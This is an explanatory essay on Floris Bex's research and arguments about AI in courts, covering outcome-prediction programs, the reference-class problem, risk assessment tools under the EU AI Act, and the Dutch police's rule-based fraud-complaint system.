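# Floris Bex on AI in courts and judicial decision-making

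## Where does Floris Bex see a use for AI in courts?

Floris Bex is a Dutch computer scientist and professor of AI and law at Utrecht University. He studies how judges and investigators reason, and how software could help them. Since 2019 he has argued, often with his former doctoral supervisor Henry Prakken, that courts can make good use of AI that searches, analyses and advises. Programs that forecast how a judge will rule have received much publicity, but he objects to judges using those forecasts as a guide to their rulings.

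Bex came to the subject through criminal evidence. In *AI & Recht*, his inaugural lecture at Utrecht, Bex (2026) recalled starting a doctorate at the Groningen law faculty in 2005, when the Schiedam park murder was much in the news. Police and prosecutors had made serious mistakes in that case, and the wrong person had spent more than four years in prison. Bex wanted to know whether logic and AI could help prevent such errors. He worked out which arguments people build on a photograph or a witness statement and how others counter them (someone faked the photo, the witness is mistaken), then turned these into a formal logic. The logic could not handle complex cases. One of his supervisors, the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen, called him and his colleagues "schema builders". The work eventually led to course material for the police academy and contributed to new standards for explaining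 criminal verdicts, but no AI system reached detectives or judges.

In 2019 Bex co-founded the National Police Lab AI, where universities and the Dutch police develop software together, and he is its scientific director. He also served as president of the International Association for AI and Law, the field's scholarly society. *AI, Law and beyond* (Bex, 2024) is the published version of the address he gave in that role in June 2023. After seeing his police work in 2018, the Oost-Brabant district court and the Council for the Judiciary, the umbrella body of the Dutch courts, approached him and supported a chair for him at Tilburg University in data science and the judiciary. He left that post for his present chair in March 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Police and the judiciary should themselves take responsibility*, and now divides his time between the computer science department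 and the law school.

### Three kinds of AI

Much of what Bex says about courts depends on which kind of AI he means. In the 1980s, the term mostly meant knowledge-based systems, in which people write down rules and a program applies them. His example is the rule that if you have income, you owe tax on it. Enthusiasts expected such programs to do the work of doctors and lawyers, but lawyers turned out to do more than apply rules. The technique is still used where the law is simple and stable, and anyone can read and check the rules. It works poorly with ordinary language and vague legal concepts, as Bex conceded in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law*, and writing down everything an expert knows takes a very long time. Researchers later developed argumentation logics, the subject of Bex's thesis, in which rules have exceptions and arguments count for or against a conclusion.

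A machine-learning program finds statistical patterns in a large body of past data instead of following rules that someone has written. If the word "self-employed" often appears on tax returns that led to a high bill, the program will predict a high bill for the next person who types it in, without applying any tax law. This works well on photographs, speech and free text, which are hard to handle with written rules. But it is often hard to explain the program's answer, and harder still to explain it in terms of legal rules.

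Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, apply machine learning to enormous quantities of text and can generate an outcome together with a fluent legal justification. In the 2026 lecture Bex described a buyer who has paid for a parcel that never came and asks ChatGPT whether to report a fraud. The advice reads like a lawyer's, but the model produces it by predicting a likely answer, so it may rest on court judgments that do not exist, or on American law. A year earlier he had told Utrecht University that these models "are not very good at logical reasoning, or applying specific laws". Such assessments quickly become outdated. His point about the parcel holds up better, because a persuasive justification does not prove that legal reasoning produced the answer.

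### Searching, analysing, supporting

In 2019 Bex gave a lecture on what courts could learn from the police's use of AI. The judiciary's journal, Rechtstreeks (2019), published a report of it, so the wording is partly the editors'. In *Artificiële intelligentie in de praktijk*, Bex (2019) named three uses: searching documents quickly and cleverly, analysing what courts do, and "supporting and deciding".

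Searching and analysing use much the same technique. People label example sentences by hand, and a machine-learning program learns from them to label new ones. Applied to past judgments, it could mark up the structure of a ruling or pick out references to statutes, earlier cases and even particular legal arguments. One can then count how many cases a judge has heard, see what they were about and how they ended, and try to predict the next ruling. In *The legal prediction industry*, Bex and Prakken (2020) added summarising documents and retrieving similar cases to these uses.

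The third use comes closest to the judge's own work. Bex's example was a system for appeals against traffic fines, which he and colleagues later built. The system takes the letter of appeal and returns either a conclusion ("well founded" or "unfounded") or a further question for the person appealing or the prosecution service. He thought machine learning alone would very probably not be enough. Like the system he was then building to take in fraud complaints for the police, this one would need explicit legal rules and a search procedure for working out which conclusions are possible.

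Bex and his colleagues had set four requirements for police AI, which he also applied to the courts. The system must be accurate, with as few errors as possible, and transparent, so that someone can explain its important decisions. It must be steerable (*aanstuurbaar*), so that people can find its errors and keep improving it. It must also be efficient, because a citizen who is asked many needless questions may give up halfway.

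These qualities are too general to serve as tests. Bex attached no figure to accuracy in court, and he considered the police system largely accurate enough when it classified about 80 percent of sentences correctly. A judge might want a lower error rate. Transparency and steerability give more guidance because they favour a particular design. An official can read a written rule and change it if it is mistaken, but can't do the same with a pattern buried in a trained model. This partly explains why Bex still includes written rules.

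Bex advised starting small, with a system that supports a decision but does not take it. That is narrower than his own label of "supporting and deciding", and he did not say at what point a court might move from supporting to deciding. He also held that you have to build a real system before you can debate the dangers of AI realistically. Many fears about "robot judges" do concern machines nobody has made, but an institution that has paid for a system also has a reason to want it to pass scrutiny.

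In 2019, Bex suggested that a court might want AI to tell the judge that colleagues had decided a certain way in 95 percent of similar cases. He left the idea open then, but within a year he and Prakken opposed it.

### The algorithm as expert witness

Bex and Prakken sorted predictive programs by what they predict. An algorithmic expert estimates a fact relevant to the case that a human expert or the judge would otherwise have to estimate. Their examples are the chance that someone will reoffend and the nitrogen emissions of an activity that needs an environmental permit, which the Dutch program AERIUS calculates. An outcome predictor forecasts the ruling. They see no fundamental objection to algorithmic experts in court, but they think an outcome predictor may inform a judge only if it can justify its result on legal grounds. In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial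 decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) defined decision predictors in a way that excludes tools that estimate the risk of reoffending, because such tools give no final decision.

They explain the difference with a medical comparison. A doctor and a program both judge from a picture whether a birthmark is cancer, and examining the cells under a microscope shows which was right. Because they perform the same task and are judged by the same standard, it makes sense to say that one outperforms the other. They argue that the same is true of predicting reoffending, since we know whether people who left prison offended again. A judge and an outcome predictor do not share a task, because the judge has to decide the case and the program only forecasts the decision.

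The judge's own competence also matters. A judge can examine the grounds for an answer on a point of law, but is a layperson on nitrogen. For a nitrogen estimate, it makes more sense to ask specialists whether the program is good enough in general than to examine the grounds for that one estimate. Bex and Prakken therefore set two conditions. The judge must have sufficient insight into the quality of the algorithm, and there must be rules and procedures for admitting algorithmic experts, as there are for human ones.

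*AI-risicotaxatie* (de Vries, Bijlsma and colleagues, 2021), which Bex co-wrote with four others, covers reoffending, the more contentious of their examples. It confirms that judges are not experts on reoffending, so they usually take advice from behavioural specialists, who generally use a risk-assessment instrument. Judges often follow that advice, so the estimate can determine whether someone loses their liberty as a precaution. In a large meta-analysis cited in the article, only 41 percent of the people whom existing instruments marked as future violent reoffenders did reoffend. Tools built with machine learning did about as well as the older ones at the time, and better in some circumstances.

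The data used to build a tool can also be biased, which weakens the comparison with the microscope. Developers may train a tool that predicts reoffending on arrest records. If police officers arrest members of one ethnic group more readily, the tool will wrongly rate more of them as high-risk. It may still score well when tested against more arrest records, because those records have the same bias. A court assessing the tool's quality therefore has to ask what its developers counted as reoffending. De Vries and colleagues point out that older statistical instruments can have this problem too, so it is not specific to AI.

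Some of the questions are moral and legal rather than technical. Locking up a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are both errors. Machine learning makes it easy for designers to build into the program how much worse one is than the other, but that is a value judgement. The law should determine how many false alarms are tolerable, and the five authors complain that Dutch law does not do so clearly. The danger must be "plausible", but the standard of proof and the definition of the danger are both uncertain. I think this is the main gap in the 2020 proposal, because specialists can report an error rate to the judge but cannot say whether it is low enough to justify detention.

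The Dutch probation service advises judges with the help of OxRec, a program whose developers fitted its statistical model to data on 37,100 Swedish prisoners. On 12 February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security concluded that OxRec is a high-risk AI system under the EU's AI Act, which brings duties on transparency, human oversight and robustness. The inspectorate exempted three instruments for sex offenders because people had devised their scoring rules. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) found that distinction unconvincing, because all four instruments draw on statistical research and whether a method is called statistics or machine learning depends partly on who is using it. A broad reading of the act's definition of AI could extend it to everyday statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would exclude a score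 that can lead to someone losing their freedom. Bex and his colleagues leave the choice to the European Court of Justice. High-risk status would give judges part of what Bex and Prakken asked for, since the act requires such systems to be sufficiently accurate and transparent, but a court would still have to decide when to admit the score.

### Predictions for people other than the judge

Bex sees a use for outcome predictors when the person using the forecast is not the one deciding the case. A forecast can tell a litigant what the court will probably do. Bex and Prakken mention the chance of winning and the likely damages, which help a party choose between suing and settling. Even a mediocre program can help, since a company that is often in court gains if the program is only slightly more accurate than the employee who used to make the estimates. The forecast doesn't have to be based on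 the merits of the case, but a party will get more from one that is, because the party can then present those grounds to the court.

A common worry is forum shopping, where parties file in whichever court gives them the best chance of winning. Bex and Prakken answer that solicitors have always done this for their clients, and that courts could use the same statistics to keep the differences between them small. They do not discuss cases where one party can afford the software and the other cannot.

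Researchers can use the same programs to study courts across many cases. They might examine how the political preferences of US Supreme Court justices influence their decisions, whether one court is stricter than another in comparable cases, or whether judges are harsher just before lunch, a famous finding that other researchers dispute. Bex and Prakken think exposing such biases can help improve judges' decisions, though some people fear it will damage confidence in judges. The practical obstacle in the Netherlands is access, since the courts published only 4.6 percent of their 2018 cases online. Patterns in so small a share may reflect which cases were published as much as how judges decide.

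### Courts as developers

Bex told Utrecht University in 2025 that organisations central to the rule of law, such as the courts, "should themselves take responsibility on the subject of AI" and work with universities on systems that respect European values and fundamental rights. In the 2019 lecture, he said courts would need digital files, because computers can do little with paper, as well as room to experiment and patience, because the benefit of some AI is unclear at first. He also said that lawyers and engineers must work on the systems together, and that courts should employ or hire people who can talk to the developers. He warned that organisations tend to drop a system once it more or less works and look for something newer, even though a system in daily use needs continued attention.

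The Police Lab is his evidence that a public body can manage this. According to his presidential address, the lab had 20 doctoral candidates in 2023, most of whom worked part-time at the police while writing their theses. In 2019 he credited the lab with putting the Dutch police ahead of the rest of the world in the responsible use of AI. That claim deserves some caution, because he runs the lab and offered no comparison with other countries.

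Courts would also have to choose which systems their judges may consult. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compare this to deciding which law journals to make available. The court assesses the general quality of the source, using studies with legal experts and actual users. The individual judge then weighs what it offers on its merits and does not adopt anything automatically. Judges can also take part in the research. One of the first projects to follow from the Tilburg chair was the doctoral research of Manuella van der Put, a judge who drew on her own and her fellow judges' experience to study what AI can and cannot do in reaching a judgment.

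## Should a judge be guided by a prediction of the outcome?

In 2018 a Dutch judge expected that judges would soon have to explain why they had departed from an algorithm's prediction of the outcome, and that those who departed too often would have a problem. Prakken (2024) asked whether such a requirement makes sense in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, a talk he gave with thanks to Bex. It makes sense if a good program predicts the normal decision, the one most competent judges would take, because a judge then needs something special about the case to justify departing from it. In two 2021 papers, Bex and Prakken argued that we can't treat the prediction as the normal decision. Most of their argument holds up, though they conclude more from it than it supports.

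### What the programs go on

Some outcome predictors use only case metadata, which has no bearing on who is right. The best known, by Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017), predicts US Supreme Court decisions from details such as the kind of case, the date and the lower court it came from. It got 70 percent right, but Bex noted in 2019 that clever guessing gets 67 percent. No lawyer could use the kind of explanation such a program might give as an argument in court. In Bex and Prakken's simplified example, the explanation is that the Supreme Court will uphold the lower court's decision because it usually does so in economic cases under Chief Justice Roberts.

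Other programs look for word combinations in the text of a case. One, by Masha Medvedeva and colleagues, predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find that a state violated a particular article of the human rights convention. It was right in 75 percent of cases. The Court finds a violation in 76 percent of its cases on average, so someone who always answered "violation" would do about as well, but would miss every case without one. The word combinations that pointed most strongly to a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant". When the researchers trained the program only on cases older than those it had to predict, its accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 percent.

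Many of these programs also use information that a real forecaster wouldn't have. They work from the text of the judgment, which the judge wrote with the decision already in mind. Prakken cites a survey by Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers on "predicting" judgments. In 159 of them, the programs needed the decision they were meant to predict. The programs in the other twelve scored below 80 percent.

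The third type uses legally relevant factors. Kevin Ashley and colleagues built such programs for American trade secret disputes. People read each case and marked, for example, whether the information gave a competitive advantage, whether anyone had signed a non-disclosure agreement and whether a rival could have worked out the secret from the product. The programs predicted between 82 and 88 percent of the decisions correctly and could point to similar precedents. But marking the factors takes a lot of work and is already a form of legal interpretation, so the programs' accuracy is partly due to the people who did it.

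### Where prediction stands now

The US figures have improved. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) further trained an openly available language model on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. The model predicted 82 percent of 56 cases correctly from the lower court's decision, the parties' briefs and the oral argument transcript. Always predicting that the Court would overturn the lower court would have scored 73 percent, since the justices mostly take cases they suspect the lower court got wrong. An online league of human forecasters scored 76 percent. The older metadata program scored 75 percent on the same term, and 73 percent once Stiglitz removed information unavailable at the time of the argument.

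This is real forecasting, and it beats the simple rule. But the program's lead over the human league is about three cases, and it correctly predicted only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the 2025 term. They concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment, and they predicted too many ideological splits in politically charged cases that the Court then settled on narrow, technical grounds.

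Predictions of the European court's decisions show less sign of progress. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free-speech cases and tried three sets of instructions. Always answering "violation" would have been right 17 times. The model was right 17 times under two of the sets and 18 times under the third. It had help, because the facts came from the Court's own judgments and the researchers supplied a list of the precedents the Court had cited. Law students rated the model's legal reasoning almost the same whether its prediction was right or wrong. With so few cases, all on one article of the Convention, the result can't settle how predictable the Court is.

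### From a test score to a single case

Bex and Prakken ask what a judge with one case to decide can learn from a program's good test score. They define the decision probability as the probability that an arbitrary competent judge, given this particular case, would take the predicted decision. They write it as Pr(X | "X"), the probability of decision X given that the program predicts X. The obvious way to estimate it is from the program's precision, which is the share of test cases with a prediction of X that really ended in X. Suppose that share is 80 percent.

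That figure describes past cases. To apply it to future ones, we have to assume that judges will keep deciding on the same grounds, that the mix of cases will stay the same, and that the program got its test cases right for the right reasons. If a country was in a civil war during the years the training cases came from, for instance, the program might have learned that complaints against that country usually succeed. The European program's drop to 58–68 percent shows how far accuracy can fall when a program is applied to future cases. Stiglitz rightly tested on a later term, but warns that a new justice or a change in politics could make the patterns out of date.

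If the assumptions hold, the 80 percent applies to future cases as a group, but the judge is deciding only one of them. To give that case a probability of 80 percent, she has to assume that nothing else she knows about it matters. Prakken gives the example of Claudia, an Italian who is allergic to pasta. Even if 98 percent of Italians eat pasta every week, it would be a mistake to conclude that Claudia is 98 percent likely to. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Any case belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and it is irrational to use the figure for a broad group when you know something relevant that sets your case apart. A judge who has read the file always knows more about the case than the program's prediction.

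Bex and Prakken imagine a program that is always right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the program predicts that the claimant will win in 1,000 cases, of which 700 are clear and 300 are hard. If it is right in all the clear cases and 100 of the hard ones, its precision is 80 percent. But it is right in only a third of the hard cases, so a judge who knew that her case was hard would do better to assume the program is wrong. To find out which kind of case she has, she must study it as judges always have, and Bex and Prakken say she can then just as well ignore the prediction.

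### The objections they answer

Bex and Prakken use the example of an urn to answer the objection that 80 percent is the best figure available because nobody has statistics for the narrower group. The urn holds 80 percent red balls and 20 percent blue. The person who filled it tells you that the red balls went in first, the blue ones went on top, and nobody shook it. If you draw from the top, it is foolish to still expect red, even though you have no record of earlier draws from the top.

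Developers could also measure accuracy separately for different types of case. Bex and Prakken like this in theory, but someone then has to work out which legal differences matter, and the groups soon become too small. In Stiglitz's breakdown, for example, his program got all eight civil rights cases right but only six of the ten on criminal procedure. A judge would want to know about a difference like that, but groups this small can't show whether it is real.

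Many programs can also give a probability for an individual case. Bex and Prakken replied in 2021 that this probability may have little to do with whether the prediction is correct, since a program can assign a high probability to a wrong prediction. More recent evidence weakens this reply. Stiglitz checked whether justices voted to overturn about 70 percent of the time when his program put the chance at 70 percent, and did the same for other probabilities. Over some 500 votes, the predicted and actual rates differed by about six percentage points on average. But this kind of accuracy, which statisticians call good calibration, does not remove the reference-class problem. A forecaster who gave every case that term a 73 percent chance of reversal would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have told the justices nothing about any particular case.

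Bex and Prakken reject the skin-cancer comparison because a judge and a predictor have different tasks. In their 2020 article, they add that the proper medical counterpart would be a program that predicts which diagnosis a doctor will make without a microscope. If the doctor misses a tumour and the program predicted that, the prediction counts as a success. "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision," they write. Court records also contain mistaken decisions, and a predictor gets credit for matching them.

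I put more weight on this reply than on the reference-class argument, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the programs are. If a program were right in 980 of 1,000 cases, a group in which it was right only one time in three could contain at most 30 cases, and a judge would rarely see one. A perfect predictor would have no such group, but it would still repeat every mistake that judges make.

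### Would judges become more consistent?

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the two papers, but the case for such tools was already familiar. Supporters appeal to equality, arguing that people in the same position should get the same decision whichever judge they face. Boris Babic and colleagues, whom Bex and Prakken quote, suggest training a program on a person's past decisions to forecast what they would decide "absent lapses in rationality". The program could then warn a judge who was about to depart from that forecast.

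The problem these supporters describe is real. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) studies bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, using a separate model trained for each judge. Small formulas could reproduce most of the judges' decisions, but in some cases the formulas differed a good deal from judge to judge, so similar defendants got unequal treatment. Bex and Prakken had written that there was no reason to assume in advance that judges without algorithms are less consistent, but there is now evidence of inconsistency, at least in Harris County. Bex and Prakken accept this use of prediction, however, because it is a way to examine a series of decisions and doesn't guide a judge in making the next one.

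Whether a prediction would help with the next one depends on what consistency means. In their second 2021 paper, they distinguish three meanings.

If courts made every judge follow the same program, different judges would decide the same case in the same way. The program's accuracy would then rise to 100 percent, because judges would repeat even its mistakes, and people would come to regard whatever it predicted as the law. Stiglitz gives a good example of what courts could lose. Before *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools, a program trained on earlier decisions would plausibly have predicted that the challengers would lose.

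It may also mean that judges decide similar cases alike. A prediction alone doesn't help with this, because it doesn't show which cases the program treated as similar. Two texts can be nearly identical but differ in the one word that matters legally, or look quite different but involve the same legal point.

The third meaning is that of a gambler who bets on many cases. The gambler wants to be right as often as possible overall, and usually knows little about each case beyond the prediction. Bex and Prakken agree that the gambler should use the program.

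### Fewer errors or individual justice?

The legal scholar Giovanni Sartor asked them why a judge shouldn't think like the gambler. If research showed that judges make fewer mistakes on average when they always follow the prediction than when they look at all the particulars of a case, he asked, wouldn't it be more rational to follow it?

Bex and Prakken say this depends on what courts are for, which they call a matter of legal policy. A bank that lends to thousands of people sensibly relies on statistics about groups of customers to limit its total losses, but an individual customer wants the bank to look at her own circumstances. Judges deciding a case have no use for outcome predictors, they say, if the law aims at individual justice. If the aim is to reduce errors in the long run, Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to using predictors, provided someone can show that the error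 rate falls.

This is a large concession, but they also raise practical obstacles. Building a program that provably reduces errors may need major technical advances. A judge who followed it every time would very likely break current rules of procedure, which expect judges to consider the particulars and give reasons. If judges are allowed to depart from the prediction, the reduction in errors may disappear. Law also has no instrument for showing which decisions were mistakes, so it is hard to see how anyone would run the study that Sartor's question assumes.

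The choice they offer is also less simple than the comparison with banks suggests. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the customer suffers and the bank may hardly notice. A court's mistakes harm the people in front of it, so a lower error rate means fewer of them suffer an injustice. If Sartor's supposition were true, a litigant who knew nothing yet about her own case would have good reason to prefer the court that followed the program, but she would give up the chance to have a judge consider what is unusual about her case. Many people think they have a right to that even if it leads to more mistakes overall, and the reference-class argument can't show whether they are correct.

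### Does the prediction tell the judge nothing?

The reference-class argument shows that 80 percent is not the probability for this case. Bex and Prakken go further and say that predictors without legal explanations "do not give any useful information to judges". That doesn't follow, because the reason not to stick to 80 percent is that the judge should use everything relevant she knows, which includes the program's prediction.

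Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 predictions, the judge has studied the file and thinks her case is equally likely to be clear or hard. The prediction is certain to be right if the case is clear and has a one-in-three chance if it is hard, so its overall chance of being right is two in three (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓). That is less than 80 percent, but the prediction still gives her information about what her colleagues would do. It tells her nothing only if she puts the chance of a hard case at three in four, which lowers the figure to one half. Claudia's allergy is a misleading example in this respect because it settles the matter by itself, which most of what a judge knows about a case does not do.

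Bex and Prakken have a better reply in their second paper, where they ask how a judge should combine the prediction with the particulars. The calculation above is possible only because its numbers are invented. Neither Stiglitz nor Raina and colleagues measured how often a program is right in the cases judges find hard, or whether judges who see its prediction get better at judging what their colleagues would do. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) comes closer. It tested three language models from 2024 on US cases that had split the judges, and the models agreed with the court between 46 and 54 percent of the time, about as often as a coin flip would. They agreed with each other more often than with the court, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Newer programs may do better. The one Stiglitz built got six of the eight five-to-four decisions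 right.

A judge would also have to ask whose behaviour the program predicts. Stiglitz's program learned the leanings of nine particular justices and used the questions they asked at the hearing. It correctly predicted seven of the 15 decisions upholding the lower court, but only three without the hearing transcripts. If a justice consulted it, the prediction would partly reflect her own inclination. Bex and Prakken asked about an arbitrary competent judge, and a program for a trial court with hundreds of judges might come closer to answering their question.

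Even then, the judge would learn only what her colleagues would probably do. Bex and Prakken accept that judges have always been interested in this, and that broad agreement among colleagues is some evidence that a decision is right. If a program predicted that most of them would disagree with her, she would have a reason to read the file again. But a colleague who disagreed could explain what she had missed, which a program that only predicts outcomes can't do.

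## What reasons must legal AI give, and what kind of AI can give them?

A program that could explain what the judge had missed would be more like that colleague, and Bex and Prakken do not rule out using one in court. They say its explanation should give reasons on the merits of the case, of the kind a court could put in its own judgment. The judge should weigh those reasons and disregard the program's accuracy score, and even the fact that it made a prediction, because, they write, "only the content of the explanation" can indicate whether the decision is a good one.

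Bex and Prakken illustrate the problem with a sentencing decision. Suppose a judge cares whether a defendant would lose his job by going to prison. Employment correlates with where people live, so a defendant's address will help a program trained on past sentences predict his sentence. The program's explanation might then be that this man must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice gets a conditional sentence because he lives on Manhattan's Upper East Side. No court could give that reason, even though the prediction may well be right.

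Bex and Prakken point out that even if a program's explanations are usually sound, its accuracy score is based on past outcomes and has nothing to do with the particular reasons the program gives now.

### Which programs pass

Programs that predict from case metadata alone can't give legal reasons, since the name of the chief justice, for example, is not an argument for either party. Programs that predict from word combinations can't give them either. The words describe the facts of the case, but the programs can't pick out the legal reasons in a text, so nobody can tell whether a prediction rests on legal grounds or on something like an address.

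Programs that use legally relevant factors can give better reasons. In 2020 Bex and Prakken thought such programs could give explanations familiar to lawyers. In a trade secret dispute, for example, a program could say the claimant should win because claimants won earlier cases in which the information gave a competitive advantage, even though a rival could have worked out the secret from the product. A year later Bex and Prakken were more cautious about programs that learn the link between factors and outcomes statistically. Such a program can report how often it was right in cases with the same factors, but that is still a statistic. It can also show the judge similar cases, but a list of cases isn't yet a legal argument. Bex and Prakken left open whether such a program could do more.

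Bex and Prakken are most hopeful about knowledge-based systems, which can show their steps because they reach an answer by applying a model of legal reasoning. Those steps may still be legally unsound, so Bex and Prakken want legal experts to rate the explanations and experiments to test whether judges decide better with them. In 2021 they found such studies rare, although Dutch researchers had run several in the late 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who decided on social benefits. They attribute the shortage partly to the newer programs' accuracy scores, which a computer can calculate without consulting a lawyer.

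The drawback is still that people have to do legal work first. The most accurate trade secret program, at 91 percent, relied on people to mark the factors and to enter by hand how these relate to the decisions. A judge who marks the factors in a new file has to think about it in legal terms, as she would without the program, and Bex and Prakken accept that this makes the program less useful. A court would gain much more from software that could find the factors itself.

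### The police complaint system

Bex's main example of such software comes from the police. They receive about 60,000 reports of online trade fraud a year, for instance about web shops that take the money and send nothing. Some describe no crime, because the seller sent the wrong product by accident. The police used to check every report by hand. In 2018 they introduced a program by Bex and his colleagues that reads the report, asks for missing information and advises the citizen whether to file an official complaint. It was still on the police website in March 2026.

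The program's rules come from police policy and Article 326 of the Dutch Criminal Code, which covers fraud. The developers wrote them in an argumentation logic so that rules can have exceptions. In the simplified version Bex published, a case is fraud if the buyer paid, the seller didn't send the product and the seller used deception. A false location or a false website counts as deception. A delivery failure is an exception because it undermines the conclusion that the seller didn't send the product.

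Suppose a buyer writes that she has paid, that the seller gave a false location and that nothing has arrived. The program extracts those three facts from her text. It can't conclude fraud yet, because the parcel may still be on its way. Three other facts are unknown: whether she has waited for it, whether the website was also false, and whether the delivery failed. The website no longer matters, because the false location already establishes deception. The program has no argument yet that the seller didn't send the product, so a delivery failure would have nothing to undermine. The program therefore asks whether she has waited. If she hasn't, it explains that it can't conclude fraud for that reason. If she has, only a delivery failure could defeat its argument for fraud.

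A standard algorithm needed several minutes to work out which facts could still change the conclusion. That is too long for someone filling in an online form, so Daphne Odekerken, Bex and colleagues devised an approximation that does it almost instantly.

This design comes close to what Bex and Prakken want from legal AI. The reasons it gives the buyer are the rules and facts that produced the advice. A lawyer can compare the rules with the statute, and the buyer can see whether the program has her facts right.

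The police evaluated the program internally. Bex said in his presidential address that its advice matched what case workers would have recommended about 90 percent of the time, but he put the figure at 80 to 90 percent in a companion paper. The time per complaint fell from around two hours to 15 minutes, and citizens rated the program at least four out of five. However, Bex and Prakken tell judges to ignore scores like agreement with case workers, because case workers make mistakes too. Neither of Bex's accounts mentions lawyers rating the explanations, the experiment he and Prakken had called for.

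Bex presents the program as a combination of written rules and AI that learns from data, but the final version uses little machine learning. His team tried machine learning to extract facts from the complaints and got acceptable results, but in the end they relied mainly on regular expressions, text patterns that programmers write by hand. If a pattern wrongly matches "I haven't transferred the money yet" as a payment, the program will build a legally correct argument on a false fact.

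Online trade fraud also suits written rules unusually well, because the law is known and the same few facts keep coming up. Bex doesn't claim that this holds for most trials. In his inaugural lecture, he conceded that a photograph can be unclear or open to several interpretations, and that a witness statement can contain nuances that don't fit a simple logical scheme. He also recalled that investors pulled out of the knowledge-based programs of the 1980s when the programs disappointed. The complaint system shows that legal rules can work at scale on a narrow question, but it doesn't show how to write rules for a disputed murder.

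### Adding the reasons afterwards

Another approach is to let machine learning make the prediction and have a second program justify it. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) develops this approach for counter-terrorism, where Joeri Peters works with the police. The second program generates an argument about precedents between a proponent and an opponent of the predicted outcome, without looking inside the program that made the prediction.

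In their example, a machine-learning program has classified an incident with ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon as terrorism. The proponent cites an earlier terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon. The opponent objects that a sophisticated weapon counts against classifying an incident as terrorism, so the new case is weaker than the precedent. The proponent answers that the higher number of casualties compensates for the weapon. Experts can attach conditions to that answer, such as requiring at least four casualties or ruling it out if the weapon is extremely sophisticated. Lawyers argue about precedents in much the same way.

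But the method can justify any prediction. If nothing compensates for a difference, the proponent may declare that the difference doesn't matter, a move that Peters and colleagues call "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary". If the first program had predicted the opposite, the second would have produced an argument for that instead. The argument may help someone examine the prediction, but its existence is no evidence that the prediction is right.

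Another problem is how the method determines which considerations outweigh others. Experts can supply this information, but Peters and colleagues also derived it from data on terrorist incidents, using the features that most influenced the first program's predictions. For certain bombings, the year and the number of terrorists killed mattered more than the number of wounded and the ransom. That may help with the task of predicting whether an attack was a suicide attack, but in court, whether one consideration outweighs another is a legal question. A program that learned the answer from past sentences could reintroduce the Bronx as a "precedent-based" reason.

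In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach*, published in August 2026, Peters, Bex and Prakken removed from their program the move that dismisses a difference without compensation, and made the outcome depend on the argument itself. The program can now find that both outcomes are justified or that neither is, and they regard the finding that neither is justified as useful information.

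They tried it on four datasets, including one on whether convicted people reoffended. On that dataset, the better of two versions could justify both outcomes in 86 percent of cases. In the other 14 percent it could justify only one, and that outcome was right about three-quarters of the time, at least as often as the predictions of two standard machine-learning programs on the same cases. The arguments could also become unwieldy, with an average of 72 branches on the reoffending data and more than 1,000 in the largest. I would still choose this version over the first for a judge, because showing her that both outcomes can be justified makes it clear that the choice is hers.

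### What Bex says about language models

Language models seem to remove the main obstacle to all this, since they can read a messy case file and write out reasons without anyone coding the factors. Bex accepts that the reasons are convincing, but objects that ChatGPT does no legal weighing "under the bonnet". For AI to follow Dutch law, Bex argued, we have to give it that law, such as the fraud provisions of the Criminal Code, and make sure it grasps the logic of legal argument. Otherwise, on this view, its answers will rest on chance correlations between words and not on arguments.

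Prakken sounded more impressed in his own inaugural lecture in 2024, where he said that ChatGPT "can argue like a lawyer", although he too had long hoped to see language technology combined with knowledge-based AI. The two views are compatible if arguing like a lawyer means producing text that a lawyer might have written. Bex's objection depends a lot on what he means by reasoning. A model might reason badly, reason well about the wrong country's law, or give good reasons that had nothing to do with its answer, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

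In 2024 Bex wrote, citing studies from 2023, that language models were not yet very good at applying legal rules, and he repeated the criticism in 2025. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2026) supported him in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. They built reasoning tasks that have one unambiguous answer and that researchers can vary and make harder at will, so a model can't easily succeed from memory. They called the models' reasoning "brittle and poorly understood" and concluded that nobody could responsibly use it in law and evidence.

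Models have improved quickly, and the best ones at the end of 2026 can follow long and difficult chains of reasoning, so it is out of date to describe models in general as poor at logic. Lawyers also use them for real work. Maes and Kruisinga (2025) wrote in a Dutch law journal that language models can now handle complex legal texts, and that a growing body of research finds considerable gains in efficiency. But this does not make a model reliable on a disputed point of law. When GPT-5.4 predicted free-speech rulings, as the previous section described, law students rated its reasoning about equally whether its prediction was right or wrong.

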